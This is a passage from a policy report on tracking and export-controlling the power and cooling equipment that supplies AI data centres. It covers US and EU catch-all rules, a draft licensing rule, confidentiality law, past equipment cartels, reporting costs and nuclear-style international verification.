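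The department would need a new statute to demand the names of AI tenants, collect reports on American-made equipment sold domestically, or use security files to search for hidden clusters. The order lets the Secretary negotiate measures only to reduce "concerns identified in this order", which are sabotage, remote access and interrupted supply. Congress would also have to decide how far to separate grid security from AI oversight, because utilities may be less candid with CESER about their weaknesses if the same office can investigate their customers.

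A future AI register could still benefit from the rules due in December. According to McGuireWoods, the department has asked for advice on data standards and pilot programmes. A single format for serial numbers, ratings and locations would help with security, since the department cannot isolate a suspect transformer without knowing where it is. Manufacturers could later use the same format to report sales to an AI authority instead of building a second system.

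## Export controls on power and cooling equipment

Officials who license exports ask who will use a machine and for what. This is closer to what an AI authority needs to know than who made the machine, which is what officials look at under the August 2026 bulk-power order. Exporters can currently ship most large transformers, turbines and chillers from the United States or Europe without a licence because they are not on export control lists. A government that wanted to control sales to AI sites abroad could list the equipment or write a catch-all control that applied only to those sites.

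### How a catch-all control works

An American company can normally ship an ordinary chiller abroad without a licence, because ordinary chillers are not on the export control list. But a catch-all control requires a licence if the company knows the chiller will cool a nuclear weapons laboratory.

Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that "knowledge" has included "an awareness of a high probability" since 1996. In July 2025 an exporter paid a $140 million penalty in the first settlement based on that part of the definition. A seller who sees a red flag therefore has to investigate it before shipping. But if a developer orders a transformer before finding a tenant, the manufacturer may see no red flag to investigate.

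The government can also tell a seller that a particular sale needs a licence. This suits cases where officials have secret intelligence about a buyer, because they can require a licence without publishing the intelligence or sharing it with the seller.

### What the US rules already cover

The US end-use rules are in part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's BIS administers. The table shows what each rule covers when the seller knows the end use, and whether that could include a transformer for an AI site.

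| Rule | Items covered | A transformer for an AI site? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons | Any | Yes, if the site supports such weapons work |
| Military use in Russia or Belarus | Any | Yes, if the use is military |
| Military use in China and four other countries | Items on a special list | No |
| Military intelligence in China, Russia and some others | Any | Yes, if the site serves such an agency |
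| Supercomputers in China and other arms-embargoed countries | Chips, computers and their components | No |
| Advanced chip factories in the same countries | Any | No, but a transformer for the factory may count |
| Remote access to AI chips (November 2026) | AI chips, servers, related software and technology | No |

The weapons rules are the broadest. eCFR's *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses* covers items used "directly or indirectly" in nuclear explosive work, including research and design. An exporter would therefore need a licence to ship a transformer to a computing centre that simulates warheads, unless the centre was in an exempt country. Few AI sites do such work, and most transformer makers would not know if a customer's site did.

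The military end-use rule is narrower for China than for Russia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* covers any item for Russia and Belarus, but for China it covers only items on a separate list. That list, as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 744*, includes generators for nuclear plants but no ordinary transformers or chillers. It also includes some "gas turbine engines", in a category for aerospace goods. A maker of power-plant turbines would have to check the full entry to see whether its machines are covered, and a company that converts jet engines would have more reason for concern about coverage.

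The rule on military intelligence covers any item. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* names the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department as a military-intelligence end user. An American company that knowingly sold a chiller for that bureau's data centre would need a licence and should expect a refusal.

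The February 2025 text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* covers only chips and computing equipment for a Chinese supercomputer, but it covers "any items" used to produce chips at an advanced Chinese factory. A chiller that cools the factory's production hall therefore arguably needs a licence, while the same chiller for an AI data centre does not.

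However, BIS has more freedom when it notifies the seller directly. Under the same supercomputer rule, it can require a licence for "any item" going to a particular user if there is an unacceptable risk of a forbidden use, such as operating a supercomputer in China. The regulations define a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops of 64-bit computing power, or 200 of 32-bit, within about 1,200 cubic metres. About 1,500 to 3,000 H100s would provide that much computing power. BIS could therefore probably stop an American transformer from reaching a large, dense AI cluster in China by writing to the manufacturer, but it would have to know about the sale beforehand. It has a similar power over military uses.

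### Article 4 of the EU regulation

The European Union's catch-all control is Article 4 of Regulation 2021/821, on dual-use goods (goods with both civil and military uses). An exporter needs an authorisation for unlisted dual-use goods if its national authority has told it that they may be intended for weapons of mass destruction or their missiles, for a military end use in a country under an arms embargo, or as parts for illegally exported military goods.

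An exporter that itself knows of the use must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require an authorisation. This is a small supplier reporting duty. For example, a German turbine maker that learned its machine was going to a nuclear weapons site would have to report this, even though turbines are not listed.

An ordinary AI site falls outside all three uses. Even a site that trained military models would be a doubtful case, because the regulation defines military end use mainly as building goods into weapons or using equipment to develop, produce or maintain them. A lawyer could argue that a cluster used to design missiles is development equipment and that its transformer is a component of that equipment, but a court might find that far-fetched. It is also debatable whether the EU's arms embargo on China meets the regulation's definition of an embargo, because it rests on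 a political declaration from 1989.

Article 9 also lets member states control unlisted dual-use goods for reasons of public security. The Netherlands used it in 2023 to require licences for some chip-making machines. Germany could do the same for large gas turbines without waiting for the other members, but it would have to justify the measure on security grounds.

### The May 2025 guidance

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists 11 new red flags for chip smuggling. One is a data centre that does not or cannot affirm that it has the power, cooling capacity or floor space to run the chips it is buying. A warehouse with a small grid connection could not run 10,000 AI chips, so a buyer who orders that many for one may be planning to send them elsewhere.

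The guidance advises the chip seller to ask the data centre for a written statement that it has the necessary infrastructure and that the end user is allowed to operate there. It recommends visiting the site or hiring independent auditors to confirm the statement. Data centres that can run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips deserve additional scrutiny. At Scher and Thiergart's figure of 1.3 kilowatts per chip, 10 megawatts would power about 7,700 H100s.

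These checks fall on chip sellers and data centres. The maker of the site's transformers would be the best source, but it does not have to confirm anything. If a data centre in Malaysia claimed 30 MW of capacity, a supplier's record could show that it had bought only one 10 MVA transformer. A register of equipment sales could help to enforce chip controls even if no government restricted transformers.

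According to the guidance, existing catch-all rules may also apply to AI training. A seller may need a licence if it knows that a cloud company will use chips or other "commodities" to train a model for a company based in China or another arms-embargoed country, and that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) also includes "Other Commodities Used to Train AI Models" in its full title. Taken literally, that phrase could cover an electrical transformer. But the guidance's examples are all chips and servers, and the link to weapons or military intelligence would still be required.

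The warning also covers Americans who provide "support" or perform a service that may assist such training. An American engineer who knowingly maintained the turbines for a site that trains models for Chinese military intelligence might therefore need a licence, even if the turbines were Japanese.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could often rent chips abroad that it could not import. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. The new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, narrows that exception.

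A seller now needs a licence for advanced AI chips or servers if it knows that they will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is there. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), computing is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800:

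12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

These would draw about 1.2 MW with cooling. Reports of transformers above 10 MVA would do little to help find a site that small. The chip rule also adds up computing across linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it just by spreading the chips among them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to look into their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership from the countries concerned. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, and operators that start serving them later also need one. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless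 the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the seller meets reporting requirements.

The controlled items are AI chips, servers that contain them, and related software and technology, not power or cooling equipment. But the rule is a useful model for export controls on turbines because it depends on who uses the computing and continues to apply when the user changes.

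### A catch-all for AI facilities

To reach an ordinary AI site, a new rule would have to drop the weapons link and cover more than computing items. It would also need a threshold in megawatts, since a turbine maker knows its machine's output but not the performance of the chips the machine will power. A possible text is:

*A licence is required to export, re-export or transfer abroad a gas turbine, generator, transformer, switchgear or cooling plant above the set size if the seller knows that it will mainly supply a site with more than 10 MW of AI computing equipment, and that the site is in a country of concern or will provide substantial computing to a company headquartered in one. Before any sale above the set size, the seller shall obtain a statement naming the site, its operator and its main computing users. The Bureau may also require a licence for any smaller sale by notifying the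 seller.*

The second sentence imposes the KYC duty. Without it, sellers would have an incentive not to ask about end use. Under an international agreement, the rule could instead forbid use at an undeclared site. A further clause should treat a new computing user as a change of end use, so that the operator would have to apply for approval before signing the lease.

Controlling exports of this equipment would not necessarily require Congress to act. In its rule on AI chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) noted that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it impose controls without first publishing a proposal. That makes an export rule much quicker to introduce than the domestic statute an AI register would need.

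### One turbine sale

Suppose a Malaysian developer orders a 50 MW gas turbine from an American manufacturer for a data centre in Johor. The turbine is not on any export control list, and nobody involved makes weapons. Under current rules, the manufacturer would check the buyer against sanctions lists, find no match and ship the turbine.

Under the draft rule, the manufacturer would have to ask for the end-use statement. If the developer named a Chinese cloud company that would rent 30 MW of AI servers, the manufacturer would need a licence. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, 30 MW can power about 23,000 H100s, or 30 times the threshold in the November rule. A licensing officer could refuse, or approve the sale on condition that the manufacturer supervised the installation and the developer reported its tenants every year.

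If the developer had no tenant yet, the sale could go ahead, and the developer would have to apply for a licence if it later found a Chinese tenant. By then the turbine would be running, and the authorities could fine the developer but could not easily take the turbine back. They could still cut off its support, because US rules forbid anyone to finance or service an item if they know of a violation connected to it. Morgan Lewis says this creates risks even for banks. A manufacturer that learned of an unlicensed tenant would have to stop maintaining the turbine, but it would then also stop seeing the turbine's operating data.

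If the developer falsely called the site a steelworks, the rule would work only if someone checked the claim. The factors that officials already weigh for nuclear licences would help with this check. They include whether the goods suit the stated use, whether that use suits the buyer, and whether the buyer has engaged in clandestine procurement (eCFR). A supposed steelworks that ordered no furnaces would fail the first test, as would the plant at Taman, which was too small for its Siemens turbines.

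### Foreign-made goods with American parts

The Malaysian developer could also buy from Siemens Energy or Mitsubishi. US export rules apply to American-made goods anywhere in the world, so they would cover a used GE turbine that a Mexican utility sold to a buyer in Johor. They cover foreign-made goods only in certain cases.

American parts can bring a foreign-made product under US export rules. This generally happens if "controlled" American content makes up more than 25 percent of the product's value, or 10 percent for a few destinations such as Iran. Content is controlled if it would need a licence when exported by itself to the product's destination. Suppose a South Korean transformer bound for Malaysia sells for $4 million and contains $1.2 million of American steel, bushings and sensors. American content is 30 percent of its value, but if none of the parts would need a licence for Malaysia,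 the controlled share is zero and the transformer is outside US jurisdiction.

A new catch-all would not change this by itself, because under the regulations part 744 does not count when determining which parts are controlled. BIS would have to remove the minimum, as it has done for AI chips. Morrison Foerster describes the November rule as a "see-through" provision, which continues to cover American items built into foreign products.

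According to Morgan Lewis, the US has more than a dozen foreign direct product rules, which apply to some goods made entirely abroad with American technology. Such a rule could cover a foreign turbine if its maker used controlled American designs or software. These rules work well for chips because nearly every advanced chip factory depends on American tools. But Siemens and Mitsubishi have their own turbine designs, and Chinese transformer makers could probably replace any American parts that subjected them to US controls. Joint controls by the United States, Germany and Japan would be more effective than a US rule based on the American content of German and Japanese turbines.

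### Listing the equipment

Governments usually agree in international groups on which items to control. The *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025), for example, uses a letter code for entries from each group. For most dual-use goods, that group is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members include the United States, Japan, South Korea, most EU countries and Russia, but not China.

Wassenaar's basic test is whether an item is a major or key element in developing, producing, using or improving military capabilities. Members then consider whether the item is available from non-member countries, whether they can specify it clearly and objectively, and whether they can control its export effectively. They normally leave out items that another export control regime already covers. The table gives a rough assessment of three kinds of equipment.

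| Criterion | Large transformer | Large gas turbine | Liquid-cooling unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key to military capability | No | Rarely | No |
| Hard to get outside the members | No | Yes, for the largest | No |
| Clear specification | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Exports can be controlled | Partly | Yes | No |

Large transformers are easy to define by MVA rating and voltage, and their weight makes them hard to smuggle. But Chinese companies make many of them. Sieyuan Electric told China Daily that it operates in more than 100 countries and regions (*Chinese firms unfazed by US grid equipment curbs*, 2026). A Wassenaar control would not restrict its sales, and grids everywhere need transformers for non-military purposes.

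Large gas turbines are the strongest candidate for export controls, because the three leading manufacturers are all in countries that belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement. There is also a precedent for specifying them, because the Wassenaar control list already covers marine gas turbines above about 24 MW that meet a fuel-efficiency test, and some of the technology for making turbine blades. The case is weaker for smaller turbines, because the Chinese company Dongfang Electric has had a 50 MW model in commercial operation since 2023, and 20 of those could power a 1 GW campus.

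**A liquid-cooling unit** pumps coolant to plates mounted on the chips and transfers the heat to the building's water system. It is more specific to AI than the other two, since air is usually enough to cool ordinary servers. The Wassenaar Arrangement lists certain fluorocarbon liquids designed for cooling electronics. But the unit itself is essentially pumps, heat exchangers and controls, so a buyer could assemble one from industrial parts. Chinese and Taiwanese companies also make these units.

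Under US rules, a product has foreign availability if buyers can actually get goods of comparable quality from abroad in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. A foreign manufacturer must therefore be able to supply the product, not only offer it for sale. While turbine factories have waiting lists of several years, a buyer refused by GE Vernova may not get a comparable machine soon. Foreign availability is thus lower than one would expect from the number of manufacturers, but it will rise as factories expand.

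The foreign availability criterion affects policy. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the licence requirement for exporting certain short-endurance commercial drones to most Wassenaar members, citing the drones' "broad foreign availability".

Any new Wassenaar entry also needs the agreement of every member, so Russia could veto it. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, other members have increasingly worked around its veto. From 2024, the United States, Britain, Japan and others added similar controls on quantum computers and some chip-making equipment to their national lists. The EU added such items to its common list in 2025. The countries that make large gas turbines could do the same, but they would still have to persuade each other that a power-plant turbine belongs on a list of goods of military concern.

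### Frequency changers and customs codes

Export control lists already include some electrical equipment because of its role in making nuclear weapons. The gas centrifuges that enrich uranium spin so fast that their motors need electricity at an unusually high frequency. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export controls, therefore lists frequency changers with a multiphase output of at least 40 volt-amperes, a frequency of at least 600 hertz and frequency control better than 0.2 percent.

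This definition leaves out most industrial motor drives, which run at much lower frequencies. A pump manufacturer can usually sell its drives without a licence, and a buyer that insists on 600 hertz has to explain why. Transformers that supply AI sites have no such distinguishing feature, since they run at 50 or 60 hertz like those that supply towns.

In 2025, Nvidia announced a design that feeds 800 volts of direct current to very dense racks of AI chips. Converters built for this design and installed inside the data centre would probably be more specific to AI than anything in the substation. But electric vehicle chargers use similar components, and a state hiding a cluster could choose an older rack design.

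By contrast, after 2022 the United States and the EU banned exports to Russia of broad classes of industrial goods, identified by the codes that customs officers already use. In May 2023 the US extended its controls to every item in three chapters of the customs tariff. These chapters cover nearly all machinery and electrical equipment, including liquid-filled transformers above 10 MVA (code 8504.23), most gas turbines above 5 MW (code 8411.82), refrigeration machines and heat exchangers.

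A ban by customs code is simple to enforce because officials do not have to prove what the seller knew. It suited the aim of weakening Russian industry because harm to ordinary factories and power plants was part of the policy. If used to control AI, the same ban would stop thousands of sales to towns and factories in order to prevent a few to data centres.

The codes could be more useful for reporting. American exporters already have to file an electronic declaration for most shipments worth more than $2,500, giving the product code and the ultimate consignee's name and address. BIS can use these filings to enforce its rules. It could search them for transformers above 10 MVA, and a rule could add a field for the site's computing operator. The search would miss a unit of exactly 10 MVA, like the one in the earlier example of a 5,000-chip cluster. The filings also leave out domestic sales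 and, generally, exports to Canada that don't need a license.

### The case for controls and the objections

A turbine control adds little where AI chip controls work. If the Chinese cloud company in Johor wanted to rent American chips, the November rule would already require a licence for them. A control on power equipment would be useful mainly when the chips were smuggled or came from a Chinese manufacturer such as Huawei, because those chips also need electricity and the three big turbine makers could refuse to sell the turbines to generate it.

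Another advantage of controlling turbines is that a government could announce the control in advance and consult the industry without setting off much of a rush to buy. BIS argued in 2023 that a six-month delay before its chip controls took effect would have let Chinese customers stockpile equipment. Turbine buyers would find stockpiling much harder, because the factories are booked for years.

Chinese manufacturers are the main reason to doubt that controls would work. AI developers in China can use Chinese transformers and draw power from a grid that relies relatively little on gas, so denying them Western turbines would hardly matter. Controls would have more effect in places such as the Gulf or South-East Asia, where developers want large gas plants quickly. Even there, Chinese suppliers would have a reason to advertise that they don't check their customers. China Daily reports that industry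 observers think earlier US import restrictions led Chinese equipment makers to find customers in more countries. An export ban would help them by cutting off some of their competitors' customers.

Industry also made this objection to the chip controls. A member of Congress relayed a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by basic American goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it shared the concern about controls that disadvantage American companies and intended to keep the controls focused.

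Lost sales would not hurt turbine makers much at present. If BIS blocked the $100 million sale to Johor, the manufacturer could probably offer the production slot to the next customer in the queue. A chiller maker has no such queue and would lose the order. In the long run, even a turbine maker could suffer if buyers began to see American equipment as unreliable, because with each sale it would also lose decades of service income.

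China could also retaliate. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for several rare earths, including yttrium, which turbine makers use in heat-resistant blade coatings. If China refused those licences in response to export controls on turbines, it could delay turbines for hospitals and towns in countries outside the dispute.

Export controls would harm some civilian power systems in any case. A gas plant beside a data centre may also supply the public grid, as Entergy's new units in Louisiana are meant to. If a licensing office took six months to decide on a similar plant abroad, households there would also wait for that power. The word "mainly" in the draft rule would exempt many shared plants, but it would also give developers a reason to connect a few thousand homes and call the whole plant a utility. An exemption limited to the share of capacity that serves the public would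 be harder to abuse. Replacements for failed grid transformers should not need a licence.

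## Trade secrets, competition law and compliance costs

A register of orders, like a file of export licence applications, would give a government information that manufacturers and their customers now share with very few people. Companies would probably worry more about who else could see that information than about the work of filing reports.

### What an order file gives away

Suppose a developer orders two 50 MW gas turbines for an unannounced site. The manufacturer's file includes the price, the address, the capacity, the delivery slot and perhaps an option to buy two more. A rival manufacturer could use the price to undercut the next bid. A competing AI company could calculate that 100 MW will run and cool about 62,000 H100s, and use the delivery slot to estimate when they could start running. If the developer still needed to buy the neighbouring fields, their owners could ask for more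 money.

Investors could also profit from the register, because large deals move share prices, as happened with Entergy's shares after its agreement with Meta. An attacker could use the register to find the slow-to-replace transformers that supply the country's largest AI sites.

American officials have long treated such details as sensitive. The Department of Justice's legal opinion *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* (1981) quotes a member of Congress who said customers' names and prices should be trade secrets. In a court case published on Justia, the Commerce Department argued that even the names of export licence holders could reveal something of competitive value when combined with other information.

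Some of this information is already public. Air permits list turbines, GE Vernova announces its total orders every quarter, and the government can publish ocean shipping manifests, although CustomsMobile notes that a shipper can ask the government to keep the name and address on an outward manifest confidential. The register would be more dangerous because it would combine these details in one place, often years before construction starts. An authority could reduce the danger by leaving the price off the form, since it does not need the price to find a site and could ask for it later if it had to calculate a fine.

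### Protection in US law

If the Commerce Department collected information about orders under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, manufacturers could request confidential treatment. The U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* would then bar officials from publishing or disclosing the information unless the president found that withholding it was against the interest of national defence. Anyone who wilfully broke this rule could face a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

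The Export Control Reform Act protects licence applications in a similar way. Its *Enforcement* section in the U.S. Code requires the Commerce Department to withhold them from the public unless the Secretary decides that release is in the national interest. The same clause covers information from any reporting requirement under the Act, so it would protect end-use statements collected under a catch-all control on turbines.

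A competitor could also try to get the records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal documents. The Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when a company customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A turbine order fits that description well unless the buyer has already announced it in a press release.

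The Trade Secrets Act also makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose business secrets without legal authority. In 1981 the penalty was up to $1,000 and a year in prison, plus loss of the job, and Congress has since raised the fine. These penalties may deter officials from leaking, but they don't protect the data from foreign hackers. BIS called the information in its 2024 proposal on AI reporting "extremely sensitive", yet under the text on govinfo, companies would send their quarterly notices by email. An equipment register would need an encrypted portal and a log of everyone who opened a record.

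### Gaps in the protection

Agencies may still be able to share records with each other when the law bars them from publishing those records. The 1981 opinion concluded that the Commerce Department could give export records to law enforcement and intelligence agencies, because the confidentiality clause barred only disclosure to the public. Officials who received the records would face the same penalties for leaking them.

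The older part of that clause, like section 705, barred information from being "published or disclosed", so a court might read section 705 the same way. The section's history also supports that reading. From 1953 to 1992 it included a paragraph that barred disclosure of price-control records "either to the public or to another Federal agency", with a few exceptions. The current text has no such wording. The Export Control Reform Act is clearer. It requires officials to share relevant information with other agencies that enforce export controls, and allows sharing with the rest of the government case by case. Congressional committees can also obtain the records.

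Wider sharing could make companies less candid. A developer running rented turbines close to the limit of a permit exemption might fear that environmental regulators would search the register. A new statute could specify which agencies may see individual reports and for what purposes.

Neither law says whether the government may give the records to another country. Sending them to a foreign regulator is arguably not public disclosure, but the United States might be unable to enforce its penalties against a foreign official who leaked them. Congress has dealt with this directly in other laws. The U.S. Code's *Title 50, §4588*, on investment abroad, lets the Secretary approve disclosure to allied governments for national security. The U.S. Code's *Confidentiality of information*, part of the law that implements the chemical weapons treaty, makes an exception for the treaty's Technical Secretariat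 and generally requires the government to give notice before it discloses protected information in the national interest.

The protection might also weaken if the law behind it expired, and the Defense Production Act may have lapsed. A federal appeals court faced a similar problem in 1978, after an older export law temporarily lapsed. In its decision, published on Justia, the court called the lapse's effect on confidentiality a "thorny question" and did not resolve it, because the law's secrecy clause did not qualify as a FOIA exemption anyway. Congress has since written an explicit FOIA exemption into the Export Control Reform Act, but section 705 does not mention FOIA. In *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024), its response to the BIS proposal, the technology trade group asked for an explicit exemption. An equipment law should include one and keep it in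 force for old records even if the reporting duty ends.

### Two cartels among equipment makers

Competition law matters here because makers of heavy electrical equipment have exchanged information illegally before. From 1988 to 2004, makers of gas-insulated switchgear, a compact type of high-voltage switchgear, told each other about calls for tender and agreed who would win. *Commission fines members of gas insulated switchgear cartel over 750 million euros* (European Commission, 2007) describes how they shared out projects by quota and prepared sham bids to make the tenders look competitive. Japanese and European companies also agreed not to sell in each other's home markets. The cartel's members used code names, encryption and anonymous email addresses.

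The European Commission's *Commission fines producers of power transformers* (2009) describes a simpler cartel, in which Japanese and European transformer makers agreed orally to stay out of each other's home markets. This "Gentlemen's Agreement" lasted from 1999 to 2003, and the companies met once or twice a year to reaffirm it. The fines totalled €67.6 million. In each case, the first member to report the cartel escaped a fine.

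The table shows five companies that the Commission found had taken part in one or both cartels. Where companies were jointly liable for part of a fine, the table counts that part for each of them.

| Company | Switchgear fine, 2007 | Switchgear fine after appeal | Transformer fine, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | €396.6 million | Unchanged | None (immunity) |
| Mitsubishi Electric | €118.6 million | €79.5 million | Not in the case |
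| Toshiba | €90.9 million | €61.4 million | €13.2 million |
| Alstom | €65.0 million | €58.5 million | €16.5 million |
| ABB | None (immunity) | None | €33.8 million |

Areva, Fuji and Hitachi were in both cartels. The switchgear case also involved Schneider, VA Tech and a Japanese joint venture.

The appeals changed the size of some fines but left the main findings in place. *The General Court reduces the fines of certain members* (General Court of the European Union, 2011) explains that Alstom had received the same increase as Siemens for leading the switchgear cartel, although Siemens had led it for much longer. The court also annulled the fines on Toshiba and Mitsubishi because the Commission had treated them unequally in calculating them, but it confirmed that both had taken part. The Commission then set lower fines, and Toshiba's became final only in 2017 (Court of Justice of the European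 Union, *The Court upholds the €61.44 million fine imposed on Toshiba*, 2017). Toshiba also lost its appeal over transformers (Lexgo, *Court of Justice dismissed Toshiba's appeal in the power transformers cartel case*).

Some of these businesses now belong to companies that would have to file reports. Siemens Energy was once part of Siemens, Hitachi Energy took over ABB's power grid business, and General Electric bought Alstom's.

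### Keeping reports away from rivals

Members of a cartel need to know whether the others are keeping to the agreement, and a shared database of orders would let them check in minutes. Competitors learn nothing from a report that goes only to an authority, and a company that files one because the law requires it has not made an agreement with anyone. The risk to competition comes from the information the authority sends back to companies.

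The threshold for full know-your-customer checks could reveal a buyer's other orders to a supplier. Suppose the law required these checks once a site's total orders passed 100 MVA, and the authority told a transformer maker that its 40 MVA order had taken the site past that threshold. The maker would then know that its customer had bought at least 60 MVA elsewhere. The authority could avoid this by asking the buyer the extra questions directly. Likewise, a dealer who looks up a used turbine's serial number should learn only whether the seller is its registered owner, not where the turbine has been.

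Published totals can also reveal a company's sales when there are few manufacturers. GE Vernova has reported 20 GW of turbine orders and reservations in a quarter. If the authority announced a total of 30 GW for the three leading makers, and Siemens Energy's share was 6 GW, Siemens Energy could subtract both companies' figures and work out that Mitsubishi had 4 GW.

Under former guidance from American competition agencies, hospitals could generally take part in a price survey if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and each figure combined data from at least five hospitals, none of which supplied more than a quarter of the data. The agencies withdrew the guidance in 2023, but it still shows why safe totals would be hard to publish for large turbines, which have only three leading makers. The authority could combine turbines with gas engines and other generators,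 or publish only broad ranges.

A three-month delay would also be too short. Customers reserve turbines up to five years ahead, so even two-year-old order figures would still describe the manufacturers' current queues. The delay should start at delivery instead of when the order is placed.

A trusted third party, such as a statistics agency or an accounting firm, could hold the individual reports and pass on only those for sites above the threshold. This would limit what the authority's staff could leak. But the third party would be another target for hackers, and it should not also advise manufacturers. Investigations would also be slower, because officials following a lead about one buyer would have to ask the third party for reports of smaller orders. Strict access rules inside one agency would probably be enough for a first version of the register.

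### What reporting would cost

The estimate below is for a US law that covers makers, importers, rebuilders, rental companies and brokers. All counts and hours are assumptions. The short notices cover small orders, shipments, resales and moves of rental equipment.

| Task | Number a year | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report, seller's part | 2,000 | 6 | 12,000 |
| Full report, buyer's part | 2,000 | 4 | 8,000 |
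| Short notice from a seller | 20,000 | 0.5 | 10,000 |
| Training, software and audits at each seller | 200 | 100 | 20,000 |
| **Total** | | | **50,000** |

EIA's cost estimate for its proposed data centre survey works out at about $95 an hour. At that rate, 50,000 hours a year would cost $4.75 million.

BIS expected the 2024 proposal on AI reporting to cover no more than 15 companies and take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. The equipment law would take ten times as many hours in total, but the average seller would spend 210 hours on it, compared with 333 for each AI company. CCIA said that 333 hours "vastly underestimates" the work, so the estimate for equipment may also be too low. If there were five times as many short notices and every other task took three times as long, the total would be 170,000 hours, or about $16 million, which is about a sixth of the price of one new 50 MW turbine.

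The average understates the burden on small firms. A broker who sells three transformers a year would still need the 100 hours of training and software, which would cost about $9,500. Exempting small brokers would create an obvious way to evade the rules, so a free web form and a short guide would be better. The authority would need about nine people to handle the reports if they spent 3 hours on each full report and 40 hours on the one in ten that looked odd.

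Delays could cost far more than reporting. If the authority held 1 percent of the 2,000 orders at shipment for a month each, those 20 holds would cost developers $284 million, about 60 times the cost of the reporting. This uses the estimate of $14.2 million per month of delay quoted in Power Magazine's sponsored article. The total is an overestimate, because some sites would be waiting for a grid connection or a building anyway. Even so, the authority should raise its questions when the buyer places the order, so that the factory can keep working while they are answered, and hold a shipment only when it has new evidence.

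### Objections from industry

The recorded objections come mainly from technology companies, think tanks and lawyers, and concern other reporting duties. The view that turbine and transformer makers would resist a duty aimed at AI is therefore an inference, based on their incentives. Their customers value secrecy, and the manufacturers have full order books, so they have little need for the government's help.

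CCIA considered quarterly reports too frequent and wanted one or two a year, with 60 days instead of 30 to answer follow-up questions. Equipment makers would report each order as it came, and a maker that sold nothing would file nothing. Congress could adopt CCIA's suggestion to let companies affirm that nothing has changed for the yearly confirmation of a site's tenants. A 60-day deadline is reasonable for routine questions, but not when a shipment is about to leave.

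*Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024), from the technology think tank ITIF, argued that computing power is a poor measure of an AI model's risk because a model that uses less of it may be more capable. An electrical transformer's rating is an even worse measure of risk, but it is useful for finding large sites, which is the purpose of an equipment register. ITIF also worried about open-source projects, which often have no clear owner, a problem that rarely arises with transformers.

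In 2026, much of the argument was about who should check customers. Morgan Lewis, advising data centres on the export rules for AI chips, wrote that data centres "are not the police" and warned that many of their judgements about customers would inevitably be wrong. Transformer makers could say the same with better reason, since they know less about the computing their equipment powers. A rule that covers every machine above a set size would spare them most of these judgements. The law should also protect a seller that passes on a customer's false statement in good faith, much as it protects American banks when they report suspicious transactions.

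Data centre operators also regard their energy use as proprietary. Maksimov cites a 2024 study of 13 major AI data centre operators, of which only Google published the electricity use of its AI hardware. Maksimov proposes that the government remove names and combine the figures before publishing them. This would work for energy statistics, but an authority looking for undeclared sites needs the names and addresses, so it would have to keep the individual reports confidential and publish only totals.

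Manufacturers' complaints about the August 2026 bulk-power order suggest that they would also want precise definitions in an equipment register. These are easier to write for a register than for that order, because a transformer's rating is on its nameplate, while the origin of its software may be hard to trace. The public consultation on the questionnaire that CCIA requested would help settle the remaining doubts, such as how to count a rebuilt turbine.

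The hardest objection to answer is that customers would buy from suppliers that ask fewer questions. Applying the duties to importers would deal with this inside the United States, but a Chinese competitor could still offer to keep orders secret for customers abroad.

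## Sharing equipment data under an international agreement

If every country that makes heavy electrical equipment collected the same reports and shared them, a buyer would gain little by switching suppliers to avoid being reported. Governments could also use the reports to check what other governments say about their own AI sites. Nuclear inspectors have had a similar system since the late 1990s.

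### The nuclear model

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that civilian nuclear programmes are not a cover for weapons. It used to concentrate on the material and activities that states declared. According to the IAEA, this changed after the discovery of a secret weapons programme in Iraq, which already had a comprehensive inspection agreement. The discovery showed that inspectors also had to look for undeclared activities. States can now add an Additional Protocol to their existing agreement, based on the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997).

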